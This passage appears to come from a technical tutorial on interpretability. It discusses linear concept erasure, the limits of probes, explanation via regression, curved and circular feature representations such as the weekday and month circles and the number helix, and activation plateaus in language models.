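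The guarantee is narrower than the paper's subtitle, "Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form", may suggest. It covers only least-squares probes for numerical labels and convex losses for classes, which excludes accuracy and AUROC. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the groups have equal averages. Suppose a score is always 0 in group A, while in group B it is −1 three quarters of the time and 3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression gives the score no weight. Yet ranking inputs from high to low gives an AUROC of 0.75 for group A, and a threshold at −0.5 classifies 87.5% of inputs correctly if the groups are equally large.

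The guarantee also applies only to the data set as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a linear probe may be unable to read gender across all biographies but still able to read it among those of nurses. Repeating step 3 inside each cluster of the remainder is therefore worthwhile, since what looks like a new property of one cluster may be the property that was removed.

### When a nonlinear probe finds the removed property

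All of these methods remove only the linear information about a label, and a nonlinear second probe may find the rest. Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, had this problem with networks that predict molecular properties. He wanted to know what they represent about a molecule's shape, apart from its composition. He described composition by six numbers (the shares of five elements and the number of atoms), regressed the activations on them and kept the residuals.

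As a check, he then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A penalised linear probe had a held-out R² of about −0.003, slightly worse than always predicting the average label. Boosted trees, a flexible method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, scored between 0.68 and 0.95 on the same remainders.

A label with three values is enough to reproduce the effect. Let y be 0, 1 or 3 with equal probability, and let the activation be y². The best straight-line fit to y² is 22y/7 − 6/7, which leaves remainders of 6/7, −9/7 and 3/7, respectively. Their covariance with y is zero, so a linear probe on the remainders scores 0. But the three remainders differ, so a decision tree recovers the label perfectly.

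Steier describes the trees' scores as inflated and recommends linear probes for this kind of work. The activations do contain nonlinear functions of composition, which the trees can detect, but it would be a mistake to present the trees' scores as evidence of information independent of composition. If a label takes only a few values, subtracting the average activation for each value removes curved as well as linear relationships between the label and the average activation. In the example with three values, this leaves zero. It would not remove the effect of a label that changes only the spread of the activations.

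Steier's best control doesn't depend on how composition is removed, because it compares structural isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. Composition can't help to tell them apart. He took 38,784 pairs of isomers and trained a linear classifier to predict which molecule had the larger HOMO–LUMO gap, an energy difference between two of its electron orbitals. The classifier was right for 66.5% to 94.6% of pairs, depending on the network, when given the remainders, and for 52.5% when given the part of the activation that composition predicts, which is the same for both molecules.

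The second probe's score also depends on which variance it is measured against. In one network, ViSNet, the remainder accounted for 51% of the variance in the HOMO–LUMO gap. When Steier removed composition from the gap as well, the figure rose to 83%, because the total no longer included the roughly 39% of the gap's variance that composition alone accounts for.

### Principal components of the remainder

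A new direction in the remainder does not necessarily represent a new property. Kutluozen and colleagues looked for such a direction in their simulated networks, whose inputs depended on only two numbers. They took the highest-variance direction among those the probe ignores, removed whatever the probe's output could linearly predict, and plotted what remained against the two decoded numbers. The points lay on a flat plane in the network trained with a strong weight penalty, but formed a saddle in the untrained network. The extra dimension there was a curved function of the same two numbers, which PCA alone would not have shown.

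PCA can also fail to find a dominant component. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) studied image models on pictures that vary in known attributes, such as shape, colour and position, in every possible combination. For each attribute value, they averaged the activations of all pictures with that value. They then added up the averages for each picture's attribute values and subtracted the sum from its activation. The sums accounted for roughly 40% to 60% of the variance they measured. In CLIP and SigLIP2, two models trained to match images with captions, the rest was spread over many components, with no dominant one, on all three data sets.

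Uselis and colleagues conclude that the unexplained variance is "not structured". Their method could hardly have shown otherwise, because they first projected the activations onto the directions that their attribute probes read, which discarded the component the probes don't read. They also whitened what was left, with good reason. In one of their toy cases, an activation with no information about the second of two attributes had an R² of 0.991 because the first attribute dominated the variance. Whitening cut this to 0.564.

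But whitening gives every direction a variance of 1, and with every combination present, subtracting the averages can only lower that variance. If the sums account for 60% of the variance, the remaining components have an average variance of 0.4 and none can exceed 1. The largest is at most 2.5 times the average, so a dominant component was almost impossible from the start.

An even spread of variance would not rule out structure. Points at the eight corners of a cube vary equally in every direction, so PCA singles out no direction, even though the points form eight perfectly tight clusters.

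### Explanation via regression

Principal components are more informative when the researcher controls the inputs and can work out what each component follows. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, built a method on this idea, which they call explanation via regression. It appears in the first versions of the paper. It starts with functions g₁, g₂, … of the prompt t, which the researcher chooses by hand, and predicts the activation from them:

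h(t) = c + g₁(t)b₁ + … + g_k(t)b_k + e(t).

Each b is a direction in activation space, and e(t) is the remainder. The researcher computes the principal components of e, works out which property of the prompt they vary with, adds a function for that property and fits the regression again. The researcher repeats these steps until the functions account for most of the activation's variance.

Engels and colleagues applied this search to Mistral 7B's activations on 49 prompts about which weekday comes a given number of days after another. They drew a grid with the starting day on one axis and the number of days on the other, and used the top three components of the remainder to set the amounts of red, green and blue in each cell. Parts of the remainder that depend on the starting day or the number of days appear as horizontal or vertical stripes, and parts that depend on the answer appear as diagonal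 stripes. At layer 25, after they fitted a separate function for each starting day and each number of days, the prompts formed a circle ordered by answer in the top two components of the remainder.

The method has two advantages over training one probe after another. The researcher does not have to guess the missing property in advance, and the regression also gives the direction in which the activation stores each function.

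The method's weak point is its stopping rule. Engels and colleagues write that once the functions explain most of the variance, they make up the entirety of what the activation represents. This claim is too strong, because the last few percent of the variance may contain something the model depends on, and different lists of functions can fit equally well.

With only 49 prompts, even a high R² should be compared with what pure noise would produce. Subtracting the average leaves 48 degrees of freedom, and the functions for the starting day and the number of days have 12 free slopes in total, so they would account for an average of 12/48, or 25%, of the variance of noise. A circle in the answer would account for another 2/48, or about 4%. But noise would hardly ever put the answers in order around a circle, so the plot is better evidence than the R².

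### Controls

A second probe needs a control for its flexibility. Steier cites Hewitt and Liang (2019), who showed that a sufficiently expressive probe can be accurate even on random representations. The simplest check is to shuffle the second property's labels, retrain the probe and score it against held-out labels shuffled in the same way. Its R² should be zero or slightly negative.

Repeating the removal with shuffled labels tests whether removing the real label revealed a cluster or component. If it appears just as clearly with shuffled labels, it may well be real, but the removal did not reveal it. Clustering needs its own baseline, because many algorithms return as many clusters as the researcher asks for. Running the same algorithm on random points drawn from a normal distribution, with the same covariance as the activations after the removal, shows how distinct such clusters look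 by chance.

On held-out data, regression on the label can add the label to activations that never contained it, because it subtracts a multiple of the true label from each activation and the estimated pattern is never exact. Suppose an activation has 4,000 independent entries of pure noise, and the researcher estimates the pattern from 4,000 inputs. The estimate's error in each entry is tiny, but along the direction of the combined errors, the subtracted label varies about as much as the noise. A probe trained on a large set of new label-removed activations would predict the label with an R² of about 0.5.

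Two methods avoid this problem. The first is to fit the removal and the second probe on the same training inputs, where the covariance with the label is exactly zero, and to keep the test inputs out of both. Steier did this separately in each round of cross-validation. When he let the test molecules influence the removal, the removal took out too much, and the second probe's R² was 0.04 lower on average. The second method is to use LEACE, which doesn't use the new inputs' labels and so cannot add them to the activations.

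Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture shows how much of a finding is due to training. For instance, the figures' positions explained 18% of the activation variance in DINOv3, but 2% in untrained copies.

A researcher who puts the remainder back into the network to see what changes should compare the result with that of removing a random subspace of the same size. The *LEACE* paper does this for parts of speech in several language models. In LLaMA 7B, removing random subspaces at every layer left the prediction loss at 0.69 bits per byte. Removing part-of-speech information raised it to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method, spectral attribute removal. The paper attributes the difference between the two methods to damage that the older one does to other features, so a researcher using only that method would have overestimated how much the model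 relies on parts of speech.

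## Extra dimensions beside the probe's direction

A probe for a single number has one direction, but a network may represent that number along two or more. The probe can then have a very high R² even though the part of the activation outside the probe's direction contains another dimension that represents the same number.

### A quantity on a half circle

Suppose that t is uniform on [−1, 1] and that a network stores it as two coordinates:

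s = sin(πt/2) and c = cos(πt/2).

As t rises from −1 to 1, the activation moves along half a circle, from (−1, 0) through (0, 1) to (1, 0). Integrating over t gives

Var(t) = 1/3, Var(s) = 1/2, Cov(t, s) = 4/π², Var(c) = 1/2 − 4/π² ≈ 0.095.

The coordinate c is the same for t and −t, so it is uncorrelated with both t and s, and the best linear probe gives it a weight of zero. That probe is t̂ = (8/π²)s, and its score is

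R² = Cov(t, s)² / (Var(t) Var(s)) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986.

The total variance in the plane is about 0.595. The coordinate c, which the probe does not use, accounts for 0.095 of this, or 16%.

The probe's errors, t − 0.81 sin(πt/2), form an S-shaped curve. They start at −0.19 when t = −1, rise to 0.08 near t = −0.42, fall through zero to −0.08 near t = 0.42, and end at 0.19 when t = 1. Their standard deviation is 0.07, so noise in the labels could easily hide the pattern.

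Without noise, c adds no information about t, because c = √(1 − s²), but it makes more functions of t linearly readable. A linear probe for |t|, the distance from the middle of the range, has an R² of 0.96 with c and 0 with s alone. With noise, c also helps determine t near the ends of the range, where s hardly changes. Between t = 0.9 and t = 1, s rises by only 0.01, while c falls by 0.16.

The search described in the previous section would find c immediately. After regression on t, c accounts for 93% of the variance left in the plane, so it would be the first principal component of the residual.

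### Curves in language models

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, suggest that a network represents a single quantity along a curve through several dimensions because this makes linear operations more useful. If a network stores z along a straight line, a later layer's linear maps can extract only linear functions of z. If the activation also has coordinates for z², z³ and so on up to zᵖ, those maps can extract any polynomial in z up to degree p. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, they found that the years 1900 to 1999 lay on a curve that spanned at least three dimensions. The years were almost perfectly in order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

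Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, turned this idea into a method, the Manifold Probe. Instead of taking the label z as given, it fits a function f of z, choosing f, w and b together to minimise the average of

(f(z) − w·h − b)²,

with penalties on large weights and on functions that wiggle. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would win. The method then looks for another function, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Applied to the half circle, it would find that the sine and the cosine are both perfectly readable. Unlike explanation via regression, it does not require the researcher to guess the functions in advance.

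Modell applied it to Llama 2-7b's activations for 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The most readable function was almost exactly the release year, which is what an ordinary probe reads. Several other functions were readable on held-out works, and rotating the top five produced functions that roughly separated the decades, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44. Modell then steered the model by adding points on a three-dimensional version of the curve, multiplied by 100, to the activation at the end of a work's title. The model's answers about release dates shifted towards the chosen year, though the effect dropped sharply after layer 15. Modell compared the results with the unsteered model, not with steering along the year direction alone, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra dimensions were necessary.

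### Irreducible features

Two dimensions do not always deserve to be called one feature. A network that stores a place's latitude and longitude along separate directions could simply have two one-dimensional features. In the final version of their paper, retitled *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues propose a definition that separates the cases. They call a feature f reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b that meet at least one of two conditions:

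- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- **Mixture:** the distribution is a combination of two that don't overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions. An example is a code for dog breeds in which each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

A feature that no rotation and shift can reduce is irreducible. Real activations never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace them with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the parts over all possible splits:

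S(f) = min I(a; b).

Mutual information is zero when a and b are independent, so a low S means that the feature nearly separates. The mixture index is the largest share of inputs that fit inside a narrow band:

M_ε(f) = max P(|v·f + k| < ε √E[(v·f + k)²]),

where the maximum is over all directions v and offsets k, and ε is 0.1 in their tests. A high M suggests a mixture. A good candidate for an irreducible feature therefore has a high S and a low M.

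The half circle is irreducible by this definition because no rotation makes its coordinates independent and no straight line contains more than two of its points. It still encodes only one number, so "two-dimensional" describes the space a feature occupies, not how many quantities it encodes.

The definition also depends on the inputs, so S can change even when the network does not. Suppose a network stores latitude and longitude along perpendicular directions, with equal scales. If the researcher samples places uniformly from a square region, the coordinates are independent and S = 0. If the region is a disc, no rotation makes them independent, because a place at the northern edge cannot also be far to the east. S is then ln π − 1, or about 0.14 nats. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical and involve no intervention on the model.

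### Not one-dimensional and not linear

A footnote in the final version of the paper clears up some confusion caused by its first title, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. A circle contradicts only one part of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that each feature has a single direction. The circle lies in a plane, its points can be added to other features like any vector, and linear probes can read the sine and cosine of a point's angle on it.

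A linear probe can't accurately recover position around a full circle. If the weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle and numbered from 1 (Monday) to 7 (Sunday), the best linear probe for these numbers has an R² of only 0.66, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but their numbers are six apart.

Some features are nonlinear in a stronger sense, because no linear probe can read them. In one teaching puzzle, a small network classifies short texts by eight yes-or-no features, such as whether they mention food or a country, with over 95% accuracy on each. In one 64-dimensional layer, linear probes read seven of the features with an AUROC of at least 0.995. The linear probe for countries scored 0.487, about chance, while a small nonlinear probe scored 0.987.

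Fitting a quadratic function of the activation showed how the network stored the missing feature. Nearly all the signal lay along one axis, whose cosine similarity with the food probe's direction was 0.87. A text mentioned food if its position on this axis was positive, and it mentioned a country if its position was close to zero on either side. The squared distance from zero along this axis alone detected mentions of countries with an AUROC of 0.976. Mentions of food and countries were independent in the data, so the network had stored two unrelated features along one direction.

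In the half-circle example, a linear probe also can't extract the distance from the middle using s alone. The half circle's second coordinate makes this distance readable, whereas in the puzzle's network, later nonlinear layers compute it. Someone built that network as an exercise, so it shows that such storage is possible, but not how common it is in language models.

### Circles for weekdays and months

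To look for irreducible features without choosing a label, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions in an SAE's dictionary. Suppose a feature fills a plane. Two dictionary directions could rebuild it, but both would have to be active on most inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE is therefore likely to learn many directions spread around the plane, each active for only part of the feature. Neighbouring directions will be similar, so the method is:

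1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of dictionary directions, and group those that are connected through similar pairs.
2. For each group, rebuild the activations using only the directions in it.
3. Find the principal components of the rebuilt points, and inspect them by eye or score them with S and M.

In GPT-2 small, this produced circles for the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. In Mistral 7B, it produced circles for weekdays and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first component measured how strongly the feature was active. When Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by the product of S and 1 − M, the weekday circle came 9th, the month circle 28th and the year circle 15th. They could not explain why they had found so few other interpretable features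 of this kind.

Modell and colleagues scaled every point to length one and plotted the Mistral circles in three dimensions. They found that the loops also bend up and down, which the two-dimensional plots didn't show.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues used the 49 weekday prompts mentioned earlier, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar prompts for months. Mistral 7B completed 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give.

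They then changed the day without changing the prompt. At the position of the day's name, such as "Monday", they found the plane in which the days formed a circle, moved the activation to the point for another day, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. They measured the effect as the model's score (logit) for the original answer minus its score for the new day's correct answer. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the average difference on the weekday task was −2.58, which would make the new answer about 13 times as probable as the old one. In the early layers of both models, the edit worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

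The circle from the SAE also worked, with an average difference of −2.01. It transferred better between layers than the circle fitted directly to the prompts. At layer 6, the SAE's layer-8 circle gave −2.32, while the layer-8 circle fitted to the prompts gave 0.03. Another test moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

These experiments show that a point on the circle is enough to specify the day for the model. They don't show that the circle is the only place the model stores the day, because the edit also erased everything outside the plane. This erasure also complicates the comparison with a baseline that copied the top five principal components from the other prompt. The circle usually did better, but the baseline left the rest of the activation in place, where it could still indicate the original day.

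### A helix for numbers

The digit probes described earlier already suggested that language models represent numbers partly as angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine those angles with ordinary magnitude in one formula. They model the activation for a number a as a linear map C applied to nine functions:

h(a) = C [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

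This is a generalised helix with four periods. With only one, it would be an ordinary helix, a line that winds around an axis as *a* grows. The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight of the nine functions vary. An ordinary probe for *a* reads only the first function. The others describe properties such as whether the number is even (T = 2) and its last digit (T = 10).

They chose the periods by examining GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360, where patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out. They added 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. To test whether the fit captures what the model uses, they gave the model an addition problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the helix's prediction for the correct one, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose.

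| Replacement for the activation | Addition | Multiplying by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| Helix without the linear term | 6.83 | 4.85 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 4.84 |

On addition, the helix did better than nine principal components, which suggests that it has the right variables. Dropping the linear term, which an ordinary probe reads, lowered performance only slightly. The model may still use magnitude, because the test numbers ran from 0 to 99 and an angle with period 100 can identify each of them without the linear term. The helix did worse than the principal components on multiplication by 1.5, integer division and a simple equation, so the activations must contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

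Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence of the helix in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They propose that the models add by rotation, as on a clock face, so the angle for a + b is the sum of the angles for a and b. They could not isolate the step in which the models combine the two angles.

### Adding months in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same machinery as for ordinary sums, and then converting 14 into February. It does not go halfway round a circle of months, which would be the natural method for a model that stores months on a circle and adds by rotating.

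The circle of months is present at the position of the word "August" in every layer. But the addition happens at the last position of the prompt, around layer 18, and no circle for the answer was reliably detectable there until layers 22 to 25. That alone is weak evidence, since Feucht and colleagues looked for circles only in the top five principal components. Their transplants between prompts are more convincing. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an addition problem, the model gave the sum behind the month question more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and it never named a month. Even for month questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the transplant produced the right sum (here 30) in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum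 to a month.

The pattern of mistakes supports the same conclusion. The model was right every time when the sum was at most 12, but only 68% of the time when it was between 13 and 24. If the model were moving around a circle, passing December should not make the task harder.

The addition relies on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the MLP at layer 18. Setting them to zero cut accuracy from 95% to 24% on ordinary addition, from 81% to 37% on months and from 92% to 41% on weekdays. Each neuron responds to the sum with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. So the model adds months using the circles of the number helix rather than the circle of twelve months.

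This result is compatible with the interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which edited the day or month at its own position, mostly in early layers. Changing an input to a calculation changes the answer, whatever method the model uses. The interventions therefore support the claim that models read the day or month from the circle, but not the stronger claim that they calculate by moving around it. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they could not fully explain how it numbers the weekdays. The transplants matched best if Monday counted as 5.

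### Telling one feature from two

When a search turns up a second dimension v beside a probe's direction, a simple measurement helps to show whether it belongs to the same quantity. Group the inputs by their label y and compute

Var(E[v | y]) / Var(v),

the share of v's variance that lies between the groups. On the half circle this is 1, because t determines c. If v is instead a separate feature that merely has a correlation of 0.6 with y, and the relationship is linear, the share is 0.36. The remaining variance must come from something else, either noise or another property of the inputs. An ordinary correlation would be misleading here, since c has no correlation with t at all.

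Even with a share of 1, v could represent a separate feature. For example, a number determines how many digits it has, but a network could still represent the digit count as its own feature. When one property can vary while the other stays fixed, the researcher should choose inputs that separate them, such as books from the same year in different genres, and check which property v varies with.

A second dimension can also reflect which words tend to appear together in text. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small autoencoder to compress lists of the words that appear in passages of Wikipedia. It had no arithmetic to do, but its directions for the twelve months formed a circle. January appears with December and February more often than with August, and overlapping directions for related words make the lists easier to rebuild.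 Prieto and colleagues call such features presence-coding, meaning that each direction indicates whether a word is present. Value-coding features, by contrast, hold a number that the network calculates with, such as a sine or a map coordinate. They suggest distinguishing the two by checking whether the arrangement of the directions matches how often the features occur together.

That test is harder to apply than it sounds, as Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They studied word embeddings, vectors that a simple model learns only from how often words appear near each other. When they deleted all co-occurrences between months from the data, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" were enough to recover it. Checking only how often the months occur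 together could miss the real source of the circle.

Their theory also produces something close to the half circle. For an ordered range such as historical years, they assume that two words co-occur less often the further apart they are, with an exponential decline. If the decline is slow and the positions x run from −1 to 1, their formulas make the two leading coordinates approach multiples of

sin(πx/2) and cos(πx).

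The first dimension is the coordinate s from the opening example, so a linear probe that reads only this dimension has an R² of 0.986. The second has a quarter of the first's variance and is uncorrelated with x. Ordinary text statistics should therefore produce a bent line with a second dimension that the probe doesn't read, even in a model that never calculates with years.

A model may still use a dimension that originates in text statistics, and only an intervention can show whether it does. Prieto and colleagues give a clean example with a small network trained on modular addition, where no two numbers occur together more often than others. When they kept only the sines and cosines and averaged out the rest of the number embeddings, over 90% of their dimensions, accuracy was still 94%. When they removed the sines and cosines instead, it fell to 3%. The equivalent test for the half circle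 is to replace c with its average and leave s alone. If performance doesn't change, the network probably reads t from s alone, and c may be only a by-product of the text.

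## Gaps and clusters along a represented quantity

The weekday circle in the previous section was a curve fitted through seven points. No activations lie between Monday and Tuesday, so the fitting method determines the curve's shape there. Suppose one network stores the exact time of the week as an angle, while another first rounds the time to the nearest day. On prompts that mention only the day, both networks can produce the same seven points. The fitted circle is then the same for both, and probes that read the angle's sine and cosine score perfectly on both.

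In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave the name "continuous manifold assumption" to the belief that points throughout a fitted manifold (a curve or smooth surface) correspond to meaningful values of the concept. Supporting it requires evidence that intermediate activations occur on ordinary inputs and that they affect the model's behaviour as an intermediate value would. A circular shape is not enough, because the word embeddings in which Karkada and colleagues found a circle of months contain exactly one vector per month, with nothing in between.

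### Three causes of a gap

A gap along a fitted curve may exist because the researcher tested no inputs there. Someone who tests only years ending in 0 will see ten clusters per century, whatever the network does with the other years. The quantity itself may also have no values there, just as there are no whole numbers between 9 and 10. Or the inputs may express intermediate values, but the network assigns each one to the nearest of a few discrete states. We learn something about the network from the gap only in this last case.

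Uneven spacing can look like a gap too. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured the distances between the activations for different numbers in six language models. Differences between the numbers' logarithms predicted these distances fairly well. Adding a constant for pairs on opposite sides of 10 or 100, where numbers gain a digit, improved the prediction in all six models. In Llama 3 8B, the constant raised the rank correlation by 0.319 at 100, but by only 0.017 at 150, a control position where the number of digits doesn't change. Temperatures showed no such effect at about 22°C, the boundary between hot and cold. The extra distance therefore seems to come from how people write numbers, not from a category the model has learned. Without the control positions, the effect at 10 and 100 would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary unevenness.

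### Activation plateaus

One way to look for discrete states is to push an activation slightly and see how much the later layers respond. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts that differ only in their last word. Let A and B be the two activations at that word after the first layer. They replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

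for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final activation moved. When the prompts ended in "the street was very" and "the street was in", the final activation barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. The flat parts are called activation plateaus. When the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was nearly steady. Untrained models had no plateaus, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models.

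In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect through GPT-2 Large. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the jump a little steeper, so the result depended heavily on how many layers lay between the change and the measurement. Holding the MLPs' outputs fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention modules' outputs fixed made little difference.

The slope of the response gives a local measure of sensitivity. If x is the early activation and r is the late one, the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives ∂rᵢ/∂xⱼ, and a tiny step of length ε in direction v moves r by about ε‖Jv‖. The Frobenius norm summarises all directions at once:

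‖J‖_F² = Σ (∂rᵢ/∂xⱼ)².

Dividing this by d, the number of entries in x, gives the average of ‖Jv‖² over random directions v of length one. Since d is in the thousands, a large effect in a single direction may hardly change the norm.

Low sensitivity is often taken as a sign that an activation is of a kind the network normally produces, but sensitivity also depends on the activation's length and direction. In support of the first link, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found no plateaus around artificial activations assembled from an SAE's dictionary. Length matters because a point halfway between two activations is usually shorter than either, and the rescaling steps in a transformer make short vectors more sensitive. To test direction, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error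 correction in LLMs*, rotated activations without changing their length. By one measure, the most responsive direction was about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. In six models, activations left the plateau slightly sooner along directions for concepts such as gender and wealth than along mixtures of two such directions.

### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues applied these ideas to the weekday ring in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They wrote 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and filled each with all seven days. Averaging the activations for each day gave seven centroids, and a cubic spline (a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces) joined them in calendar order. Let σ(u) be the point at position u on this ring and c the centroid of the day in the prompt. They steered by replacing the activation h at the day's name with

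h + σ(u) − c,

and moved u around the ring in equal steps.

Equal steering steps at layer 2 of Llama had very unequal effects. The output probabilities and late activations changed slowly near each day and quickly between days, like a staircase. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, produced a much smoother change.

They then computed the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28 at 56 angles and 17 distances from the ring's centre. The map of its norm had seven minima, one at each day. These minima extended inwards and outwards from the ring, which explains the "spokes" in the title.

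The strength of the pattern depends on how it is measured. Along the ring, the late activation was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at the days themselves in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. For the norm, which covers all directions, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The minima in the norm are therefore shallow in Llama and Mistral and practically absent in GPT-2 XL, so the evidence for discrete states comes mainly from the response along the ring.

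Names of days are also possible outputs, and these alone could produce seven steps. Gupta and colleagues checked this by removing from the output the 14 tokens (units of text) that spell weekdays before computing the probabilities. The signal shrank a good deal, but its seven peaks remained.

The input is a harder problem because, at layer 2, the activation at the word "Monday" has passed through very little of the network, and the vocabulary has no word between "Monday" and "Tuesday". Later layers have only ever received seven words at this point, so they might well treat them as seven states even if the model represents time continuously elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a concept with discrete values is especially likely to look discrete, and leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

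### The time of day lies off the ring

If positions between Monday and Tuesday mean anything, the most natural guess is that they represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different hours and all seven days, and ran PCA on the activations at the day's name. The first component followed the hour and accounted for 19.5% of the variance. The second and third contained the weekday ring and accounted for 13.5% and 11.5%. Nearly all (99.8%) of the variation among the hours' average activations lay outside the weekday plane.

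Because principal components are always perpendicular, the 99.8% follows partly from the hour dominating one component and the days dominating two others. The clean separation between the components is more informative. Differences between hours accounted for 99% of the first component's variance, and differences between days accounted for 91% and 97% of the other two. If the model had stored the hour largely within the weekday plane, PCA would have mixed hour and weekday in the same components.

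Earlier hours moved the activation slightly towards the previous day and later hours towards the next, but never by more than 6.3°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, so a ring that represented time continuously would spread the hours of one day over roughly 26° on either side of that day's centroid.

The next experiment tested which part of the activation the model uses. The prompts ended just before a time, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and the researchers worked out the average predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time. They steered the activation at the day's name in three directions, with steps of equal length:

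| Direction of steering | Change in predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day | Less than 0.02 hours |
| Difference between "late" and "early" prompts, minus its part along the ring | 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later |
| Random direction perpendicular to the ring | Less than 0.03 hours |

The second direction came from prompts about early and late times, so its success is unsurprising. More importantly, moving halfway to another day changed the predicted hour by about a minute.

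The model therefore uses information that even a perfect probe for the weekday would miss. Removing the plane takes away 25% of the variance in these prompts, so the hour's component accounts for 19.5/75, or 26%, of the rest and becomes the first principal component. A search of what remains would therefore find the hour quickly. Someone who studied only the ring might instead have interpreted the 6° shifts as the model's representation of the hour.

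### Uncertainty and natural text

Positions between two days could also represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". They varied the wording in five steps from complete confidence in one day to complete confidence in the other, and recorded Llama's layer-28 activation at the final full stop.

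For days two or three apart, the activations formed two clusters, one on each day's spoke. As the wording became more balanced, each cluster moved towards the centre but stayed on its spoke. At an even split, the clusters' average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than at full confidence. The average of all the activations would have fallen between the two spokes, where there were few activations, so plotting only the averages would have suggested a continuous path. Five other sets of wordings gave the same pattern, but the clusters for neighbouring days were too close to separate cleanly.

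For natural text, the researchers took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane and the other 32,799 to see where activations fell in it. At first there was no obvious gap. An activation was typically 0.65 times the ring's radius from its day's centroid, and neighbouring centroids were 0.90 times the radius apart, so the clouds for different days overlapped.

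They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven resulting activations. This removes whatever the context adds equally to all the days, which is the reverse of removing the label to examine the rest. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and seven separate clusters appeared.

The researchers found little rotation of the days around the ring, and the subtraction could not have hidden rotation caused by context. But the excerpts stop at the weekday, and English often puts the time afterwards, as in "Monday evening". A language model that reads from left to right cannot include a later word in the activation at "Monday". The test therefore shows that few contexts before the weekday move its activation into a gap, but it does not cover activations at the words that follow.

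### The evidence for a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues were the first to report the shifts with time of day. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the layer-30 activations in the plane of the seven days. The early version of each day lay nearer the previous day, and the late version nearer the next. They had noted that their earlier plots had no points between adjacent days, and they designed these phrases to fall in the gaps, so the test was fair. But they did not compare the phrases with ones unrelated to time, or test whether the shifts affect the model's output.

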